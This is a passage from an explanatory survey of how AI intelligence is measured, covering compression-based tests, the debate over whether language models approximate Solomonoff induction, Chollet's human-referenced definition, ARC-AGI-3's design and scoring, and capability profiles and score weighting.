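Much of the SeqCoder models' advantage on artificial data came from the reference machine. The models wrote programs in the language that had generated the sequences, and Yoran and colleagues measured the programs' length with a code that was designed for that language and uses only a few bits to name a command. When they stored the smaller model's programs as ordinary text, the compression rate was 5.26, meaning the programs were more than five times as long as the data. Compressing the program text with GZIP lowered the rate to 0.59.

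GZIP does better on longer sequences because they have more repetition to exploit, but the language models did worse. On 8-bit audio, GZIP's compression rate fell from 0.97 for 16 bytes to 0.62 for 128 bytes and 0.40 for the full megabyte. Between 16 and 128 bytes, the share of Llama-3.1-405B's programs that were correct fell from 47.1% to 14.2%. SeqCoder-1.5B trained on 10,000 examples reproduced 27.2% of 16-byte audio sequences, but on 128-byte sequences, more than 99% of its programs went wrong within the first 16 bytes. With a million training examples, 88.7% still did. Letting the model see the result of each line of code as it wrote improved its results by only about two percentage points on audio and worsened them by around ten on artificial data.

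This is a problem for the design, because these models could rarely write a correct program for sequences long enough to distinguish finding a pattern from copying the sequence.

On a fixed set of data, a model's scores must stop improving once it finds the shortest programs. Yoran and colleagues call the test a benchmark that by definition cannot saturate, since nobody can compute the shortest program, but their reason shows only that nobody could know a score was perfect. The score also leaves out the size of Python's standard library. The 11-character program `import this` prints a poem of more than 800 characters, because the poem comes with Python.

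*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to models that work with tools. It measures the extra bits a receiver needs to reconstruct an object when the sender and receiver share the same model, tools and task description. If the system is likely to produce an acceptable answer within 1,024 random attempts, the sender can transmit the number of the successful attempt in 10 bits, plus one bit to indicate the method. If every attempt fails, the sender uses arithmetic coding. A tool's value is the average number of bits it saves.

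Tools and similar components shortened the messages in every one of the small experiments, which covered reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering and stories. Unlike accuracy, message length can distinguish between two systems that both fail a hard task completely, because they may still need very different numbers of bits. However, the measure doesn't count the size of the shared system, so a database that already contains the answer makes the message very short. The result therefore depends on how much a system has available as well as how well it reasons.

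### SuperARC

SuperARC is a compression test from a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), SuperARC was inspired by the ARC tests but uses algorithmic probability to measure how well a system finds short programs that reproduce and predict data. The study later appeared in Nature Communications. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an interview about the study, Zenil argues that compression is how science works. For example, astronomers replaced their records of the planets' seemingly irregular positions with a few laws that also predicted new positions.

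The test measures abstraction, which requires a system to reduce observations to their essential features, and prediction, which requires it to predict what comes next where that is possible. The tasks included working back from data to the process that produced it, and predicting and generating short sequences. Zenil's team then made problems of the same type more complex. They tested models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok, Claude and Gemini families, among others.

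King's College London reports that the models generally failed to get beyond "print" solutions, which return the sequence in the question. Performance fell when the problems became slightly harder, which Zenil takes as a sign that the models combine things they have seen before and cannot go further when these run out. According to the announcement, newer versions occasionally did worse than their predecessors, which the team attributes to developers optimising their models for tests based on human abilities. Neither account includes evidence for this explanation, such as a comparison of models trained with different goals.

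The finding about "print" answers is hard to interpret without knowing how long the sequences were. The tasks used short sequences, and the shortest program for a short enough sequence just copies it. In the KoLMogorov Test, the same two models copied nearly all the natural sequences they got right but only a fifth of the artificial ones, so the share of copies depends heavily on the data. If SuperARC's sequences were long enough for a rule to be shorter than a copy, the copies would be real failures.

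Neither account gives scores, the number of tasks, the names of the versions that did worse or the size of the drop. They also don't say whether the models could run code, how many times each model attempted a task, which reference machine the team used, or whether any people took the test. The announcement describes newer versions as "occasionally" worse, but when the interviewer said to Zenil that newer versions performed worse, without that qualification, Zenil agreed.

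The university also presents the study as a proof that compression and prediction are equivalent. Mazor and colleagues showed that, if one-way functions exist, such an equivalence cannot hold for every compressor when computing time is limited, as it is in real systems.

Zenil has since softened his reading of the results. The announcement reported no clear breakthrough towards general intelligence and suggested that AI may need to combine language models with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and programs. A year later, Nautilus reported that an amateur had used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem. Zenil told the magazine that people who thought pattern matching and more data were enough had been "more right than I believed", but that the systems behind such results were no longer language models on their own, since developers had connected them to symbolic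 tools. This distinction is reasonable if the question is what a neural network can do unaided, but it also means that a bare model's score may be a poor guide to the abilities of the product people use.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction is prediction with algorithmic probability, an ideal that nobody can compute. If language models approximated it, training them on ordinary text would be a way to get closer to that ideal. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues in four steps that they do.

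1. Take a trained model and a text. Arithmetic coding with the model's predictions compresses the text.
2. Combine the compressed text with the number of tokens to decode and a random seed. On a machine with the model built in, this is a program that prints the text and then uses the seed to continue it.
3. Give each such program a weight that halves with every extra bit, as in algorithmic probability, and add up the weights for all seeds. Since these are only some of the programs that print the text, the total cannot exceed its algorithmic probability.
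4. Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises the total towards the algorithmic probability.

To predict the next token, Wan and Mei divide the total for the text plus that token by the total for the text alone. For a long text, the result is roughly a quarter of the probability that the model gives the token. The quarter is the same for every token, so it cancels when the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. This family of programs then makes the same forecast as the model.

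Wan and Mei use the theory to explain why models learn from examples in a prompt. Based on it, they suggest choosing examples on which the model is least confident, which improved text classification, especially for smaller models. This result only weakly supports the theory, since most accounts of learning also imply that examples the model has not yet mastered are more useful.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue against this view. Their first argument is that the training loss is lowest when a model reproduces the probabilities in its training data, whatever these are, and does not reward short programs as such. Filtering the data or repeating some of it therefore changes the probabilities the model learns. When other researchers trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs,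 the preference for simplicity came from how they had generated the data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could still learn to search for programs, but deny that minimising the loss guarantees it.

Their second argument is about step 4. The total in Wan and Mei's construction is a lower limit on the algorithmic probability, and it can rise while remaining far below that probability. If a text's algorithmic probability is one in a thousand, training could raise the total a thousandfold, from one in a trillion to one in a billion. Other programs would still account for 99.9999% of the probability. Wan and Mei's later version of the argument explicitly assumes that the total is already close to the algorithmic probability. Zenil and colleagues therefore treat the construction as compatible with their own view, because it assumes the closeness that the loss cannot establish.

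The built-in model is another weakness. Its 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 128 billion bits. On an ordinary reference machine, every program in the family would have to include them, so each program's prior weight would be negligible compared with that of a program that printed the text directly. By the invariance theorem, program lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant, but here that constant is about 128 billion bits, more than the length of almost any text one would want to predict.

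Zenil and colleagues also object to using ordinary compression as evidence of this kind of induction. A program such as GZIP detects repeated strings, and a language model with a low loss detects statistical regularities, but the digits of π have neither and still come from a short program. A better test would compare sequences that look equally regular but come from programs of different lengths.

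They tried to separate the two abilities with 48 binary sequences generated by simple rules. Each method received the first 16 digits of a sequence and predicted the next 64.

| Method | Correct digits | Rule recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network trained on the 16 digits | 54.4% | 0% |
| Statistical compressor | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Search through possible rules, all weighted equally | 74.8% | 16.7% |
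| Search through possible rules, shorter ones weighted more | 65.4% | 10.4% |

Of the first two methods, the statistical compressor had by far the lower loss but predicted no better, so good compression did not lead to the rule. The search methods had a large advantage because the true rule was always in the list they searched. Weighting rules equally worked better than favouring short ones, which is some evidence against treating a preference for short programs as the mark of good induction.

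Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of openly available language models with up to 35 billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the next digit. Their baseline was the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far, regardless of order. A predictor that combines many methods and gives this code 10% of its starting weight assigns any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does. It therefore needs at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, more bits than the code to encode the sequence.

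After 24 digits, all 26 models had fallen further behind than that on their worst sequence. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit levelled off between 7 and 13 bits behind. Their worst sequence was a random one, where they fell behind by predicting patterns that did not exist. Three other models kept falling further behind.

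The limit of 3.32 bits follows from the choice of 10%. A true Solomonoff predictor would have a different limit, about the length of the shortest program for the Krichevsky–Trofimov code on its reference machine. If that program took 40 bits, the equivalent of five characters of text, the median model would be within the limit. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a larger limit than theirs. Models that keep falling further behind the code are better evidence of a departure from Solomonoff prediction, because a Solomonoff predictor's shortfall is bounded, although 256 digits cannot show that a shortfall grows forever.

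The result also depends on how the test measures the models' output. Zenil and colleagues ignored the probability that a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, which was 83% of the total for one model. The three models that settled also put the most probability on these other tokens. On a related measure of how much a model favours simple rules, adding a space after each digit moved one model from one end of the scale to beyond the other end. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet separate the models' preferences from the effects of the question format.

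Wan and Mei have shown that a language model can serve as part of a Solomonoff-type predictor, but not that it comes close to the ideal. Zenil and colleagues have shown that 26 models do not match one particular standard when reading digits one at a time. Neither result covers a system that writes candidate programs, runs them and discards the ones that fail. Zenil and colleagues regard recent systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as better candidates for this kind of induction, because their developers have added methods for building and testing explicit models. However, Zenil and colleagues did not measure either system.

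## Arguments for keeping humans as the reference

The best-known defence of human-referenced tests is Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defined intelligence using Kolmogorov complexity, which the compression tests also use, but rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring every system on one absolute scale. The paper also introduced the first ARC test, so the ARC series shows how the argument works out in practice.

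### Why Chollet wants a human scale

The argument has three premises:

1. An ability exists only in relation to some range of tasks.
2. No system does well on every possible task, and people are no exception.
3. Human tasks are the only range that researchers can study and judge at present.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness to show that an ability holds only within a certain range. If you tested many people on sprints, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, their results would correlate, and you could calculate a general fitness factor from them, as psychologists do for intelligence. But even the fittest person alive could not cope on the surface of Venus. The factor covers only what human bodies can do, because nobody would include an event that every person fails, and IQ tests likewise cover only what human minds can do.

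People also have odd gaps in what they can do. They quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always picks the farthest point. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem to show that no method is best at everything.

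The premise about what researchers can judge rests on how people recognise intelligence. We call other species intelligent when they use tools or something like language, but we don't see an octopus's camouflage as a sign of intelligence, although it is complex and highly adaptable. Chollet thinks we would not even notice the intelligence of a system that shared none of our abilities. He accepts that such intelligence could exist and be valuable, and he sees no reason why AI systems could not surpass people. He still calls a human frame of reference "necessary", which is a strong word because his conclusion depends on what researchers can assess today.

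### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet also complains that AI researchers kept measuring skill, which developers can raise by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its opening to the public, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

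His definition therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all tasks in the chosen range. Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the performance the system reaches. The other three quantities compare program lengths, and all of them refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough:

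- Priors are the share of this program that the system already has before training.
- Experience is the useful information that the system receives in training, as a share of the program's length. If a slow learner has to see the same information again, it counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that is still missing if you have the untrained system and the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly.

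Suppose that the shortest program is 100 bits long, and that three systems all reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner that has to see everything three times | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Specialist with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.10 |

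These systems would be indistinguishable on a test of skill. The specialist scores lowest because its developers supplied 90 of the 100 bits, leaving little for it to work out.

Nobody can calculate such scores exactly, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity and on the choice of reference machine. For practical use, Chollet recommends a simpler comparison. The tester picks a range of tasks that all the systems can learn, sets a skill level, makes sure the systems start with similar knowledge, and sees which one needs the least experience to reach that level. To compare machines with people, a test should assume only what people know from birth. Chollet takes his account of this knowledge from the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, which lists four kinds: objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

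Chollet's formula depends on humans only through the choice of tasks and the value of each, which he calls subjective. Someone could use a different range of tasks and keep the rest of the formula, and so accept his view of intelligence but reject the human scale.

### The case against a human scale

Pfister and Jud (2025) take roughly this position in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*. They agree that intelligence is the ability to create new skills, and rate an agent as more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge.

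Pfister and Jud answer the "no free lunch" theorem much as Hernández-Orallo does, by arguing that intelligence only has to work in worlds that have regularities. Test designers therefore have to assume something about the tasks, but the assumption need not be a human one. This is a good reply to one step of Chollet's argument, but it leaves open which regular worlds should count most. Weighting them by simplicity is a problem because measured simplicity depends on the choice of reference machine, and no choice is the natural one. Pfister and Jud also do not specify how to measure diversity or efficiency.

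They also argue that researchers can assess more than human tasks, because a tester can set any goal in any world as long as there is a way to measure how far the system achieved it. In one example, a system has an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and must produce a particular chemical element. A computer could check the result even though no person can picture the place. This shows that tasks outside the human range can be scored, but it is less clear what a high score would mean. Chollet wants a benchmark's designers to show that success on it correlates with success on real tasks, which would be difficult for a four-dimensional gas planet.

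Pfister and Jud propose testing each system once in each of ten unknown worlds. Their examples include building housing for astronauts on a simulated Mars, beating human players at a strategy game, and predicting sales of a new product. Most of these still involve human purposes or human opponents. They eventually want randomly generated worlds, but they have not built a generator, and they concede that human imagination limits the worlds they can create.

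Advocates of human-agnostic tests argue that a human reference narrows the goal. People might want AI to explore the world of bacteria or deep space, where human skills are of little use. Core Knowledge could even be a handicap there, just as classical physics is a useful approximation that fails for quantum phenomena. This is a reasonable objection to building human assumptions into a system, which Chollet also recommends. The objection is weaker for tests, because people can run other tests alongside a test of human-like ability.

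Pfister and Jud add that a human reference encourages developers to build skills instead of intelligence, citing the first ARC test as evidence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because a system can check a candidate rule against the examples, it can try huge numbers of combinations before answering. Real life rarely allows this. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. When OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, the computing cost an estimated $346,000, or $3,460 per task. Some competitors had also trained on artificially generated tasks, or submitted hundreds of entries to find out what worked on the hidden tasks.

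These are real faults, but they come from the test's format. A benchmark of strange worlds would have similar faults if developers could practise on its generator, and Pfister and Jud admit that enough training could bring limited success there too.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a definition that allows fair comparisons between people and AI systems, and considers existing ones too human-centred. Chen judges six of them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria: similarity to how people already use the word, exactness, usefulness to science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency does badly on the first criterion. Children learn better than adults in many ways, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. It also implies that AI systems are already far more intelligent than people, because they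 can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time.

Chollet can answer the point about memorising, because his definition counts the information a system consumes, not the hours it takes. The point about children does show that his definition differs from everyday usage, though Chollet would presumably say that everyday usage confuses intelligence with knowledge. Chen also describes two students, one of whom learns faster up to 90% of the material and the other from there on. Which student is more intelligent depends on the level of skill you choose, which is why Chollet asks testers to fix one. Chen also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's complaint is that unlimited data hides how well a system generalises.

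Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. What counts as a benefit depends on the observer's beliefs. An animal that licks its wound is acting intelligently to an observer who thinks licking helps, and unintelligently to one who thinks it causes infection. Chen accepts this, and rejects definitions based on adapting to many environments partly because they would count bacteria as intelligent. Chen therefore tests a universal definition against human intuitions about who is intelligent, which lends some support to Chollet's premise about what we can judge.

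### How ARC-AGI-3 builds unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 puts more of Chollet's argument into practice than the grid puzzles did, because a system now has to find out what the task is. ARC Prize set up its own game studio to create 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for tests that the organisers run, and 55 are private for competitions.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player met earlier. The designers want the first level to be easy enough that random play sometimes solves it. They test later levels with up to a million random moves to check that luck alone isn't enough.

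To keep the games within Core Knowledge, the designers avoid numbers, letters, pictures of familiar objects, and conventions such as green for "go". They also want each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, such as 900 lines instead of 2,000. Outside testers then play each game, which should take a person no more than about 20 minutes.

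### Objections to the scoring

The credit for a level is the ratio of the human player's actions to the system's, squared and capped just above full credit. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies counting only actions on the grounds that this penalises blind trial and error and gives people and machines a common measure.

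*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the square also penalises exploration, which a player needs when nobody has explained the game. The square makes scores hard to interpret too, because a system that completed every level with three times the human number of actions would score about 11%, and one that played the first levels perfectly and then got stuck could score about the same. A score of 7.8% alone therefore does not show that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, which is how Alberto interpreted it in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

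A score of 100% also originally required better than typical human performance. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the reference at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Anyone who needed one and a half times as many actions as that player would have scored 44%. When ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that people have solved every game, but it scores machines on a different measure. Its later baseline, the upper median of the human players, is closer to ordinary performance.

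Under these rules, a system can reason for any length of time before each move, and neither that reasoning nor what it learned in training is counted. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires. People also bring decades of experience to the test. The restriction to Core Knowledge is meant to make such experience less useful, but nobody has measured how well this works for a model trained on much of the internet.

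### From under 1% to 100%

Four leading models scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which followed, also scored below 1%, but scores then rose very quickly. The later figures come from Alberto, ARC Prize, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
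|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
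| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two columns differ in the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Before ARC Prize accepted such setups, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. With OpenAI's settings, the model scored 38.3%, almost five times the official 7.8%. OpenAI called this a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

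Chollet replied that testers may not use software made for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report them along with the cost. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the opposing view that GPT-6 Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. The standard setup is better for ranking models because it treats all providers alike. The provider's setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't forget their reasoning after every move.

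Researchers also disagree about why the early models failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an ARC Prize analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which traced their low scores to recurring reasoning errors. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes scores more to perception than to planning. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software written by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder concludes that perception was not the obstacle, but the handwritten software may have handled some of the perception for the model. If perception was a large part of the problem, the first scores understated how well the models could reason.

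By September, there was little left to measure on the human scale. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In the standard setup, its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% for about $26,000, while a medium setting scored 38.6% for about $48,000. The highest setting cost less because a model that solves a game in fewer moves makes fewer requests.

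### How quickly ARC-AGI-2 fell

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The best competition entry solved roughly 20% of its hidden tasks in 2020 and 30% in 2023, before o3 reached 87.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules with more steps, so a typical task took people about 300 seconds instead of 30.

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.9% and xAI's Grok 4 about 16%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The winning competition entry that year reached 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four competition teams had passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative had the best score, 91.25%. The system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press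 release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

ARC-AGI-2 therefore took about 16 months to go from release to scores above 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 took less than six months with the provider's setup. Part of this is surely due to progress in general ability, since the same models improved at many other things. But a high score on the grids does not require a general system. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This much smaller model scored more than three times as high as GPT-5 had a year earlier. Pfister and Jud's suspicion that specialised skill can achieve a lot on ARC looks justified for the grids.

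The competition provides better evidence about the games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on games its developers had never seen, using a system that had to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Leaked answers or enormous computing budgets are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

The ARC series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. A score near zero at launch is partly a result of this search, and is weak evidence of a model's overall level. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had made a similar complaint about IQ questions that psychologists might choose to defeat machines. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require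 new ideas.

### Do ARC-AGI and compression tests disagree about intelligence?

Both kinds of test are based on the idea that finding a short rule behind the evidence is a large part of intelligence. Solving an ARC grid means finding the simplest transformation that fits the examples, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 use program length to check that their games are new. GPT-6 Astra did well on the games by writing down their rules in a compact notation of its own and using those rules to plan.

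Compression tests and Chollet's definition of intelligence treat short programs differently. Compression tests give the best score to the shortest program that reproduces the data. In Chollet's definition, a task contributes nothing if the shortest program for the training examples already handles everything that follows. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The very short rule "true if the number is above zero" fits both examples, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

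The example shows that the shortest program is not always the best one for new cases. It is not evidence against algorithmic probability, which keeps every program that fits and gives longer ones less weight. With only two examples, algorithmic probability would still give the other answer some weight. This part of the disagreement is therefore mostly about using compression for scoring, and less about what good prediction is.

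A compression test ignores how a system acquired its program, so a system that needed a million examples can score the same as one that needed three. Chollet disagrees with this approach because he equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns. ARC-AGI-3 measures a small part of that efficiency by counting moves.

ARC Prize keeps only games that people can solve, while a compression test can use any sequence that a program can generate, including many that no person would recognise as a pattern. A model could easily do well on one test and poorly on the other. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore does not contradict the weak results that Zenil's team reported, especially since the two sets of results come from different models with different tools. Giving the same systems both tests, with the same access to code, would show how closely the rankings agree.

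## Capability profiles and what a single score hides

A capability profile lists a system's scores on several abilities separately. Researchers call a profile "jagged" when some scores are much higher than others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) credits the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In that experiment, AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

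The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues yields a profile of ten abilities, each scored out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
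| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't show that it scored zero for storing new memories, such as the name of somebody it met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and the same zero would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They add that developers often use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. For example, people paste long histories into the prompt because the model can't remember earlier sessions, which is expensive and stops working when a task builds up weeks of material. A test of the finished product may count such a workaround as an ability.

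### Unevenness needs a common scale

A model's abilities must be measured on a common scale before anyone can tell whether its profile is uneven, or in which direction. Suppose a model answers 80% of spelling questions and 40% of physics problems correctly. If the average adult gets 95% of the spelling questions and 5% of the physics problems, the model is worse than the average adult at spelling and far better at physics, even though its raw score is higher in spelling.

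Capability profiles usually use human performance as their scale. The reference person then has an even profile by definition, and almost anything else looks jagged. A scale based on pocket calculators would make people look jagged, since most of us recognise a friend's face at once but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads.

Other AI models can also serve as the reference. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score based on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions limited to benchmarks in mathematics, software engineering or cybersecurity, scaled to match the general index. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general score would suggest. On this scale, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the pattern in its title holds for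 most generations of Anthropic's models, although the gap in mathematics was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Comparing models only with each other requires no human scores, but it hides any weakness they all share. If every model scored zero for storing new memories, none of them would look weak at it.

### Search effort as a scale

A human-agnostic scale has to get the difficulty of a task from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, extends the approach of the C-test from letter series to tasks of any kind. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it. To calculate it:

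1. The tester sets a tolerance, meaning how good a performance has to be. A task has no difficulty without one, since getting through a maze half the time is easier than always getting through.
2. A search tries out possible strategies, giving priority to short and fast ones.
3. The search repeats each promising strategy until it is reasonably certain that the strategy is acceptable, because a strategy can succeed once by luck.
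4. The difficulty is the logarithm of all the steps taken, including the failed attempts and the checking.

One of Hernández-Orallo's example tasks is choosing the panel with fewer dots, which psychologists have tested on bears, pigeons and salamanders. Its difficulty would be the same for these animals and for a computer. Hernández-Orallo also warns that averaging results from different tasks may be meaningless unless the tester first relates them to tolerance and difficulty.

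On such a scale, a profile could list the difficulty at which a system starts to fail in each ability. People would probably have an uneven profile. The shortest program that recognises faces is surely much longer than the shortest one that multiplies, so recognising faces would count as far harder. We find it easy because evolution has already done most of the search for such a program.

The scale has practical problems, though. The count of steps depends on the reference machine and on what information the task includes. When a task includes examples, a short strategy such as "copy what you have just seen" may be good enough. The search, which already limited the C-test to short programs, would take impossibly long for most tasks people care about, such as translating English into Spanish.

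### Grading what each question demands

A more practical method is to have people describe the levels of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics that each grade one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

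Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and estimated each model's abilities from how its success fell as questions demanded more of that ability. In their example, a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. An average score can't support such a prediction. For example, DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition is little help in predicting whether it will solve any particular problem.

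Predictions based on the demand levels were better than those of several other methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. In the profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning and, more surprisingly, social understanding were stronger in models that reason at length before answering.

A model's profile here doesn't depend on which other models took the test, and the scales have no upper limit. But people chose the 18 demands, drawing largely on human psychology. Comparing two abilities also requires level 4 on one rubric to be about as hard as level 4 on the other. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose grading tasks by the share of humanity that can do them, which would provide a common standard but make the scale depend on human performance again.

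### Weights can reverse a ranking

Even with a perfect common scale, someone has to decide how to combine the abilities into a single score. The weights matter, as in the example of number series and mazes, and so does the averaging rule. If model P is excellent at mathematics and poor at remembering, and model Q is moderate at both, the averaging rule can determine which model scores higher.

| | Model P | Model Q |
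|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 |
| Long-term memory | 10 | 40 |
| Average with equal weights | 50 | 45 |
| Average with three quarters of the weight on memory | 30 | 42.5 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 30 | 44.7 |

P is ahead with equal weights. Q is ahead if memory counts for more, or if the weights stay equal but the tester uses a geometric mean, which penalizes very low scores more heavily than an arithmetic mean does. For this reason, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates models' scores with a range of averaging rules. With a geometric mean, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its total to zero.

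Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and describe this as one of many possible weightings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists developed the underlying theory of human abilities independently of AI, but AI researchers later chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results. The paper argues that researchers should disclose those choices.

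The choice of weights can't reverse the ranking when one system is at least as good as the other at everything. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it gets a higher overall score under any weights that count at least one ability on which the two differ.

A single score for one ability can hide differences too. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They propose measuring generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster along the scale of difficulty. As defined, the measure favours weak systems. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond gets a generality about 32 times as high as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10.

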